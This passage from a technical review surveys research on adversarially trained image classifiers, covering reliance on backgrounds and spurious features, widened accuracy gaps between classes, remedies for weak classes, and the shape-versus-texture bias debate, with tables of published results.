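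With no attack, ε is zero and the true weights θ* minimise the loss, which is then σ², so the model puts no weight on the spurious features. With an attack, the loss also penalises large weights. Moving some weight onto spurious features may then lower the loss, even though it makes the model's ordinary predictions less accurate.

### Why the attack norm matters

Whether the model gains by using spurious features depends on how the dual norm measures the weights. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 attacks, the square root of the sum of squared weights for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

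Suppose a core feature equals the target, and a spurious feature is always s times the core feature in the training data. A model with weight w₁ on the core feature and w₂ on the spurious feature predicts perfectly on this data whenever w₁ + s × w₂ = 1. The table shows which of these models has the smallest penalty when s is small and when s is large.

| Attack used in training | Weights (core, spurious) when s = 0.5 | Weights (core, spurious) when s = 3 |
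|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ | 1, 0 | 0, 0.33 |

Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks spreads weight onto the spurious feature, whatever its scale. When a model uses both features, the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them instead of using it all on the core feature. An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can perturb both to the limit, and spreading the weights doesn't help the model. Moving weight to another feature helps only if that feature is too large for the attacker to reverse. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours the spurious feature only when its scale is larger than the core feature's.

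Spurious features in real data are imperfect copies. Using one raises σ, so the model relies on it only to the extent that the smaller penalty offsets the loss of accuracy.

Moayeri and colleagues minimised the full loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. As the ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack budget grew, the model put a larger share of its squared weights on the spurious features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only when the researchers scaled up the spurious features enough. When they then broke the correlation between the core and spurious features, models that had used all the features did worse than models restricted to the core ones.

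The formula assumes unlimited training data and spurious features that are separate from the core ones. A background is fairly separate from the object in front of it, but colour can be partly core and partly spurious. The model is also linear and predicts a number rather than a class, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish that image classifiers work this way.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

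The researchers then tested twenty public networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each design, five networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five against ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets from 0.5 to 8 brightness steps out of 255. An ordinary network of each design served as the baseline.

One test used ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues' set of photographs with swapped backgrounds. It measured the *background gap*, the drop in accuracy when an object's new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. The gap was larger than the baseline's in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

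These counts may understate the effect, because adversarial training lowers accuracy and so leaves fewer correct answers to lose. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 75.8% for the baseline. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowered this network's accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the baseline.

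The other background test used Waterbirds. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's earlier layers to keep them robust, trained a new last layer on the usual biased pictures, and compared accuracy on birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds. The difference in accuracy was larger than the baseline's in all the ℓ2 networks and 60% of the ℓ∞ networks. It also grew almost steadily with the training budget, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

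The Waterbirds result shows how a new last layer uses the features it receives. Adversarial training may have made the background easier to use, or it may have removed details that distinguish one bird from another. Either change would make the new layer rely more on the background and misclassify more waterbirds on land. Adversarial training, a defence against attacks, increased the kind of biased error that the third premise describes.

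Another test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the drops in accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings as the training budget rose, under both norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this happened only with ℓ2 training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale with 1,000 classes, because a slight change to a background could make it suit a different class. That would fit their theory, but they did not measure the scale of these features.

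The twenty networks also amount to fewer than twenty independent tests, because they share two closely related designs and one training set. Tests on five other designs, each trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, showed the same pattern. Results were less uniform for ten Wide ResNets, which have more units per layer. The largest ℓ2 budget made the background gap 50% bigger, but some ℓ∞ networks had smaller gaps than the baseline. The linear theory explains why ℓ∞ training might leave a spurious feature unused, but not why it would reduce a network's existing reliance on one.

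*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which sorts the images in each class by how strongly they contain common spurious cues, also found that adversarially trained networks rely more on spurious features.

### New surroundings and damaged pictures

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks are simply worse on any unfamiliar image by comparing two test sets that depart from ImageNet in different ways.

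ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. The damage affects the object and the background alike, so a cow is still on grass. ObjectNet contains photos people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

Networks with and without adversarial training kept roughly the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C. On ObjectNet, where objects appear without their usual surroundings, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction, so their lower general accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss.

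This supports the explanation based on spurious features, but less directly than the background swaps in ImageNet-9, which leave the object unchanged. The researchers treat rotation and viewpoint as spurious too, but a chair photographed from above also shows different parts of the chair. A network that had lost some of its fine detail might struggle with such a picture even if it ignored the background.

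### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a shortcut

Wang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not universal. Their analysis depends on a feature's *separability*, the quantity m in their 2026 formulas for group accuracy discussed earlier, and on ζ, the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. A feature with a higher m separates the classes more cleanly.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure:

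1. Train a linear classifier on ordinary data.
2. Use that classifier to perturb every training example once, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

Both classifiers are tested on ordinary examples in which the shortcut matches the label half the time. If the second classifier is more accurate, the perturbations have reduced the harm done by the shortcut.

An invented example shows why ℓ∞ perturbations can help. A feature's *link* with the label is the average of the feature's value times the label (1 or −1). An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the link of every feature the classifier uses by 0.1, which matters most for features whose link was already weak.

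| Training data | Core feature's link | Shortcut's link |
|---|---|---|
| Equal separability, shortcut right 60% of the time | 1 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Core feature more separable, shortcut right 95% of the time | 2 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| Shortcut more separable, shortcut right 95% of the time | 1 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

In the first two rows, the shortcut's link weakens by a larger proportion than the core feature's, so training on the perturbed data should make a classifier rely less on the shortcut. In the last row, the core feature's link weakens by the larger proportion.

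These cases match the conditions that Wang and colleagues found. Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test across a wide range of separabilities when the shortcut was only moderately reliable. When the shortcut was very reliable, they helped only if the core feature was more separable than the shortcut. If the shortcut was also the more separable feature, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could make the classifier worse.

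The ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. An ℓ2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In the first row of the example, the shortcut has little weight, so an ℓ2 attack of comparable size would lower the core feature's link by about 14% and the shortcut's by only about 7%.

The experiments used synthetic data with two Gaussian features and a linear classifier. Perturbing the data again at each training step, as real adversarial training does, gave similar results to the two-stage procedure. But Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, where separability is hard to measure. They also set both variances to 1 in their theoretical comparison, so the more separable feature was always the larger one, and the comparison cannot show whether separability matters apart from scale.

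The analysis may still help explain the mixed results with ℓ∞ training on real pictures. Backgrounds in ImageNet are probably less reliable than those in Waterbirds, and some may be less distinctive than the objects.

### Faint features and large ones

The results on backgrounds seem to contradict the MIT experiments, which found that attacks alter faint patterns and that adversarially trained networks stop using many of them. Both findings can be true if adversarial training stops networks from using faint features but not large ones.

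Suppose a lake fills half of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Changing each of the lake's brightness values by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, requires an ℓ2 change of about 55. The largest ℓ2 budget in the tests by Moayeri and colleagues was 5. During training, the attacker can reverse the link between faint ripples and the label but can hardly alter the lake. Training therefore pushes the network to rely less on the ripples and more on the lake.

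Some of the faint patterns that a network stops using during adversarial training will be core features, such as the fine detail of fur or feathers, and others may be shortcuts, such as traces of the camera. Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between them, because its effect on a feature depends on how easily an attacker can change it, not on whether it belongs to the task. It could therefore remove a faint shortcut and still increase bias, if the network makes up for the lost detail by relying more on the background.

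This limits the second premise. Attacks may well exploit some shortcuts, but the background results count strongly against the idea that shortcuts in general make networks easy to attack. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they tested may differ from those earlier researchers blamed for adversarial vulnerability. They did not test faint shortcuts such as the compression traces in ImageNet, so adversarial training may still reduce reliance on those.

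### Larger differences between classes

Adversarial training also affects some classes much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has an equal number of images per class. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. The table shows accuracy on the two hardest and two easiest classes for an ordinary network.

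| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 88.7% | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 65.2% | 73.1% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary training, attacked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 17.3% | 33.6% | 65.7% | 59.2% |

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cars and cats on unattacked images from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for cars. Cats also gained the least protection against attacks.

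The ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, so its accuracy under attack is the same for all four classes. Adversarial training made both cars and cats harder to attack, but it also created a 48-point gap between them. Fairness got worse if it is measured by that gap, even though accuracy on the worst class improved. The fall in accuracy on ordinary pictures of cats is a clearer harm, because it affects people who never face an attacker.

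*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found similar differences on several datasets. Ordinary networks already did better on some classes than others, and adversarial training usually widened the differences. Changing the network design, optimiser or learning-rate schedule had little effect on which classes were weak, which suggests that the weakness comes mainly from the images.

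### Why hard classes lose the most

To check whether a larger accuracy gap between classes is just a side effect of lower overall accuracy, Xu and colleagues analysed a case in which average accuracy barely changes. Two equally common classes have averages at equal distances on either side of zero, but one class varies more. The researchers proved that the best linear classifier makes more errors on the more varied class, and that training against ℓ∞ attacks moves the decision boundary further into that class.

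This happens because the attacker can push every example towards the other class. The best boundary under attack is the same as the best boundary without an attack if each class's average were moved ε towards the other. When the averages are closer, the best boundary reduces errors on the compact class by allowing more on the spread-out one, as in the earlier threshold example.

Tran and colleagues found that making a classifier's error rates more equal can make it easier to attack. Xu and colleagues found that improving a classifier's resistance to attacks can widen the gaps between its error rates.

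Neither argument involves a shortcut. Benz and colleagues also found little sign that the robustness of the features explains which classes are weak. They used the MIT method to build one dataset with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. Networks trained on either dataset did better on some classes than on others.

They attribute the differences to how much classes resemble one another. A CIFAR-10 network most often confused cats and dogs. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories, most errors stayed within a category. For instance, a network often confused one kind of person with another but almost never confused a person with a reptile.

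Adversarial training, the main defence against attacks, made accuracy less even across classes. This is evidence against the practical hope behind the fourth premise, that a single remedy would reduce both adversarial vulnerability and bias, although the class results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

### Are the most robust networks the least fair?

A newer audit, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), compares 22 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. All have some defence against attacks. Seventeen classify CIFAR-10 images and five ImageNet images.

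Their method does not attack the networks. It gives each picture a score based on p, the network's confidence in the right class, and r, its confidence in the most likely wrong class:

√(π/2) × max(p − r, 0)

The score is meant as a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the network's answer, and it is zero if the network is already wrong. Averaging the scores within each class gives a robustness score for that class.

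Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four. The gap between the best and worst class scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 and tended to be larger in networks with a higher average score. The researchers see this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness.

Their own figures also support a more favourable reading. Many of the weaker networks had smaller differences between classes because they protected every class badly, and an average score of about 0.1 leaves little room for a large difference. The network with the highest average score, 0.526, also had the highest score for its worst class, 0.335, and the lowest Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average.

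The ImageNet results are more worrying because at least one class had a score of 0.000 in two of the five networks. Those networks must have misclassified nearly all of that class's pictures or recognised them with hardly any confidence. But the audit includes no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, so it cannot show how much of this is due to adversarial training.

### Remedies for weak classes

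The simplest remedy is to give weak classes more weight during training. Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight whenever its accuracy was below average and lowered it otherwise. In an adversarially trained network, this reduced the gap between the worst class and the average on ordinary pictures from about 30 points to about 10, but average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%. Under attack, accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell by more, from 48.8% to 40.2%.

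Xu and colleagues found one reason weighting alone works poorly. They separated ordinary errors from boundary errors, which appear only after an attack. When they gave more weight to boundary errors for deer, those errors fell, but the network misclassified more unaltered pictures of deer. Training that class against larger attacks reduced boundary errors without this side effect.

Their method, Fair Robust Learning, combines the two approaches. It starts from an adversarially trained network and regularly checks each class on pictures held back from training. If a class's ordinary error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, it increases that class's weight. If attacks change the predicted class of too many of a class's pictures, it increases the attack budget used to train that class. Worst-class accuracy under attack rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and average accuracy under attack rose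 from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 points.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the labels instead. A *soft label* spreads some probability over the wrong classes, such as 90% cat and 10% divided among the rest. A sharper label puts more probability on the right class, which pushes the network harder to learn that class. In a preliminary test, they used sharper labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on the hardest class, and the average across classes hardly changed.

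In the full method, the soft labels come from a larger robust network, the teacher. After each pass through the data, the method sharpens the teacher's labels for classes with above-average error and softens them for the others.

Zhao and colleagues also tested earlier remedies under the same attacks. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | No attack, average | No attack, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
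|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 86.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 84.03% | 63.90% | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 82.29% | 64.60% | 46.54% | 28.10% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 86.72% | 72.30% | 48.18% | 20.70% |
| Worst-class adversarial training | 81.07% | 69.40% | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| Teacher's labels, no class adjustment | 82.94% | 66.30% | 51.25% | 25.50% |
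| Teacher's labels, adjusted by class | 83.04% | 68.10% | 50.25% | 31.00% |

The adjusted labels nearly doubled worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack compared with standard adversarial training, but much of that gain came from using a teacher at all. The comparison with unadjusted labels better isolates the effect of the adjustment, which raised worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point.

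Balance Adversarial Training adjusts the strength of the attack for each class and tries to stop attacks from favouring particular wrong classes. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports gains of 5 to 10 points in worst-class accuracy over other methods. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the method had the highest worst-class accuracy of the defended networks on unattacked images, but under AutoAttack it was only about 4 points better than standard adversarial training.

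Adversarial training lowers worst-class accuracy on ordinary pictures, and none of these methods restores it. Even the best left it 14 points below the undefended network's. On CIFAR-100, the adjusted labels raised average accuracy under AutoAttack for the weakest tenth of classes from 2.3% to 5.6%, which still leaves those classes almost unprotected.

The remedies also balance whole classes, but correcting errors caused by a shortcut would require identifying groups within each class, as Group DRO does.

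### Demographic groups

Xu and colleagues warn that a robustly trained face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but their experiments cover only everyday objects and house numbers. *Fairness Through Robustness* studies networks trained to predict age on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labeled by race and gender, and estimates how far each picture lies from the decision boundary. Like Tran and colleagues, the researchers use this flawed task only as a demonstration.

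No practical method gives the exact distance for a deep network, so they estimated it in two ways. The size of a successful attack gives an upper limit. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of a picture, gives a lower limit for the smoothed version of the network. On UTKFace, the two methods agreed at least 75% of the time about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest.

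Pictures of people labelled Black tended to be closer to the decision boundary in every network design tested, and pictures of people labelled Asian tended to be further away. The size of the differences varied between designs, so both the data and the network seem to contribute. Networks first trained on ImageNet already showed some of these differences after a single pass through the face photographs, which suggests that the differences came partly from the earlier training.

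All of these networks had standard training, so the results show that some groups can be easier to attack without a defence, but not whether adversarial training would narrow or widen the difference. The CIFAR-10 results give reason for concern, since the classes that were hardest to classify before adversarial training gained the least protection from it. But race was not the label in the age task, and adversarial training may not affect groups within a class the way it affects whole classes.

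The researchers also added a penalty to the training loss for robustness bias, their measure of such differences between groups, and this reduced the measured differences. Unlike the class-based remedies, the penalty can target any labeled group, including groups defined by a shortcut.

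## Texture, shape and background reliance across many models

Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, so it is a poor test of whether networks that rely less on shortcuts are harder to attack and less biased. Researchers can also compare many existing networks trained in different ways. If the fourth premise is right, the networks that rely least on shortcuts such as backgrounds should tend to be the hardest to attack and the least biased.

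### How researchers compared 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 publicly available models on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They scored each model on nine qualities, including these four:

- *Object focus* is 1 minus the background gap, so a model that loses 7 percentage points of accuracy on random-class backgrounds scores 0.93.
- *Shape bias* comes from pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. It is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.
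- *Adversarial robustness* is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy. The researchers used a single-step attack and ten-step projected gradient descent, with a setting of 8 brightness steps out of 255, and combined the two results into a geometric mean (the square root of their product).
- *Class balance* has two parts. One is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across classes. The other is the same calculation for the model's average confidence in the right answer. The score is the geometric mean of the two.

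The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of measures. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| | Adversarial robustness | Class balance | Accuracy | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object focus | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Shape bias | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
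| Adversarial robustness | – | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Class balance | 0.08 | – | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Models that relied less on backgrounds tended to be more robust and more balanced across classes, as the fourth premise predicts. Models with a stronger shape bias also tended to be more balanced, but shape bias was only weakly linked to robustness. The correlation between robustness and class balance was 0.08 and not statistically significant, although the two should rise together if one remedy improves both.

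Rank correlations also don't reflect the size of the differences between models, which were small for object focus. Without the top and bottom tenth of models, object focus averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so most of the remaining models differed by only a few percentage points in how much accuracy they lost on random backgrounds.

### Accuracy, data and size

More accurate models scored better on all four measures, so some of the correlations may exist only because better training improves everything. The published coefficients allow a rough check. If r is the correlation between two measures, the *partial correlation* estimates how closely x and y would be related among models with the same accuracy, z:

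(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For object focus and adversarial robustness, the top line is 0.45 − 0.72 × 0.44, or about 0.13, and the result is 0.21. Applying the formula to the other pairs gives:

| Pair of measures | Published correlation | After adjusting for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object focus and adversarial robustness | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Object focus and class balance | 0.57 | 0.32 |
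| Shape bias and adversarial robustness | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Shape bias and class balance | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial robustness and class balance | 0.08 | −0.20 |

More than half of the link between object focus and robustness disappears, and the link between shape bias and robustness disappears almost entirely. Among equally accurate models, the more robust ones appear to have slightly less even results across classes.

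The link between accuracy and class balance is partly arithmetic, because a model that is right 99% of the time has little room for large differences between classes, whatever features it uses.

This adjustment does not account for other common causes, such as training set size and model size. Hesse and colleagues found that training on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, improved nearly all the qualities they measured. One exception was transformers' adversarial robustness, which fell from 0.21 to 0.17.

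The correlations also depend on which models are in the collection. Among convolutional networks trained on the smaller ImageNet, adversarial robustness correlated negatively with robustness to ordinary damage such as noise and blur, but among transformers the correlation was positive.

### Most of the models fail under a strong attack

The main measure uses two fairly weak attacks, which makes a large difference for some models. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary networks with versions trained using a newer recipe that takes 600 passes through the data. Average robustness rose from 0.12 to 0.47 under the two simple attacks, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. They suggest that the recipe moves pictures further from the decision boundary, but given the small gain under AutoAttack, it seems mainly to make simple attacks less effective.

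Average robustness across all models was 0.20 under the simple attacks and 0.04 under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues preferred the simple attacks because AutoAttack reduces the robustness of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 0.1, leaving little difference between them.

Switching to AutoAttack changed none of the statistically significant conclusions about correlations, so the weak attacks did not create those patterns. But most of the ranked models have almost no protection against a strong attack, so a correlation of 0.45 among them does not show that object focus would make a classifier secure.

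### Comparing models with similar designs

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models with the same or similar designs but different training. They matched 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, and 24 vision-language models, such as CLIP, with conventionally trained networks.

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ordinary | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, simple attacks | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
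| Robustness, AutoAttack | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

(A stronger attack with the same budget should not give a higher score, so the 0.68 probably reflects a smaller budget for AutoAttack.)

Shape bias rose sharply in both comparisons, but robustness and class balance each rose in one and fell in the other. Relying more on shape than texture therefore does not guarantee greater robustness or better class balance, although shape bias and class balance had a correlation of 0.54 across all the models.

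Adversarial training barely changed object focus (0.93, compared with 0.94 without it), so the large gain in robustness cannot have come from ignoring backgrounds. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' tests of twenty adversarially trained networks, in which reliance on backgrounds often increased.

The comparison with vision-language models is less controlled because these models usually train on far more images. They also classify an image by finding the class name that fits it best, without training on ImageNet's labels. Any of these differences could explain their better class balance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that training without class labels produces features that are less tailored to particular classes.

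Part of the improvement may also come from how the score is calculated. If the standard deviation across classes is 0.2 for both accuracy and confidence, class balance is 0.80. Halving the model's confidence in the right answer for every picture, without changing its answers, would raise the score to about 0.85. Vision-language models had less reliable confidence than the networks they were matched with. Across the whole collection, models with less reliable confidence tended to have higher class balance (correlation 0.49).

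Class balance is a limited measure of bias. ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects, so equal accuracy across them reveals little about how a classifier treats different groups of people. Because class balance compares whole classes, it also misses groups within a class, such as the vultures in trees in the CLIP example. Hesse and colleagues call it a simplified notion of fairness and warn that it may not reflect real-world concerns.

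### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the test behind the shape-bias score in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that texture was a shortcut and that using shape instead would make networks more robust.

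In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used this test to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They started with 1,280 pictures and dropped the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same class. They then grouped ImageNet's fine categories into 16 broad ones, such as "cat" and "elephant", and counted how often each network named the shape or the texture.

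The attack used projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the same settings as in training.

| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 26.4% | 56.5% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 65.3% | 39.8% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 25.1% | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 65.6% | 43.6% | 31.2% |
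| ResNet-50, ordinary | 22.2% | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 70.4% | 57.9% | 36.1% |

Shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises shapes, because the calculation leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In this study, each network gave such answers for between 27% and 44% of the pictures. A network that named 10 shapes and 5 textures in 100 pictures would have a shape bias of 67%, while one that named 40 of each would have a shape bias of only 50%.

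Chen and colleagues therefore also tested pictures with only one kind of cue, made from photographs that both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The adversarially trained network recognised 22.3% of objects from their silhouettes, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary one. On photographs cut into squares and shuffled, which destroys the outline but keeps the texture, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network thus depended more on shape and less on texture.

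### Why robust networks might prefer shape

The rise in shape bias could have caused the rise in robustness, or adversarial training could have caused both separately. Chen and colleagues examined the networks' internal workings and found evidence for the second explanation.

The filters in a convolutional network's first layer respond to patterns such as edges and patches of colour. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, they were smoother and blocked random noise in individual pixels. A smoother filter would also remove some fine texture, so this change could make a network both harder to attack and more reliant on shape. Smoother filters are probably not the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50's filters were no smoother than the ordinary ResNet-50's when averaged across layers.

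Adversarial training made many units deeper in the networks respond to simpler patterns, such as colours and textures, instead of whole objects. Individual units did not strongly favour either shape or texture. The networks' preference for shape seems to come from how they combine these simple features, not from units that specialise in recognising shapes.

Preferring shape over texture is also different from preferring the object over its background. A palm tree behind a camel has a shape too, and a network could use that shape to recognise the camel. This may explain how adversarially trained networks can have a much higher shape bias and still depend on backgrounds.

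### Raising shape bias in other ways

Researchers can separate the effects of shape bias from those of adversarial training by increasing shape bias in another way. One method trains networks on *stylised* pictures, which have the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicates the class. This increases shape bias and makes networks better at recognising pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues attributed the better recognition to the increased shape bias.

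Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on 20 ImageNet classes in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* They trained some ResNet-18s on stylised pictures and others on *edge maps*, black-and-white line drawings made from the photographs. Edge maps keep the outlines but remove all texture. They then trained both kinds of network further on data that included ordinary photographs.

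| Training pictures | Shape answers in 400 cue-conflict pictures | Accuracy on shuffled squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 63 | 67.2% |
| Stylised pictures | 144 | 38.5% |
| Edge maps | 155 | 34.1% |
| Edge maps, with random changes of style inside the network | 193 | 28.4% |

By both measures, training on edge maps made networks rely on shape at least as much as training on stylised pictures did. If shape bias caused robustness, the networks trained on edge maps should have classified damaged pictures at least as well, but edge maps gave no consistent improvement.

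Mummadi and colleagues then found that shape bias was highest after training on stylised edge maps, which contain no natural texture. Robustness to image damage was highest when they blended these edge maps with the original photographs, but the blending sharply reduced shape bias. They conclude that stylised pictures improve robustness by adding variety to the training data, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product.

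They also found that ordinary networks already contain shape features but give them little weight, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found for bird features on Waterbirds. Adjusting only a small set of parameters that rescale the network's internal values raised shape bias considerably.

A broader test gave a similar result. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with 39 kinds of altered picture, such as rotated, darkened or blurred ones. They tested each network on 17 sets of unusual pictures, five with changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and twelve with damage, such as noise and blur.

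Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on images with altered styles but worse on damaged images. The first result partly follows from how shape bias is measured, because the cue-conflict images used to calculate it are also one of the five style sets. The most helpful alterations to the training images had no obvious connection with texture. Darkening the images helped most, followed by stretching and squeezing parts of them, then shifting them sideways.

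Neither study tested adversarial attacks, so they count against a general link between reliance on shape and robustness but do not rule out a link with adversarial robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) includes attacks and compares 48 models by their preference for shape or texture and their sensitivity to fine and coarse detail. These measures were not enough to predict accurately how well a model would perform across ordinary images, corrupted images, changes of style and attacks.

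### Are ImageNet networks biased towards texture at all?

The cue-conflict test may also exaggerate how much networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of its design:

- The "texture" often includes recognisable pieces of objects. In one picture, a boat carries the texture of a chair, and parts of chairs are visible in it.
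- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.
- People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

A forced choice between two cues shows which one a network relies on when they conflict, but not how much it relies on either in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from 16 classes and also tested 20 people on them, showing each photograph for a fifth of a second.

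The researchers cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted *local shape*, meaning the shapes of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

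| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the fine shuffle destroyed local shape, but only a fifth when the filter reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. If so, networks in the cue-conflict test may have been responding to local shapes, such as the pieces of chair in the boat image, rather than to texture.

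The comparison between the two losses is uneven because the filter left 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape, according to the researchers' own measurements with nearly the same settings. If the filter had removed as large a share of the texture, a network might have lost much more accuracy. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could confuse a network for other reasons. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce each cue without eliminating it and can leave visual traces of their own.

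The results are also consistent with a weaker version of the original claim, that the ResNet-50 relied on texture much more than people did. When texture was reduced, the network lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods lost about 13%. Texture reliance therefore depends at least partly on training, and results from older ResNet-50s may not apply to newer models.

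### Human-like vision and robustness

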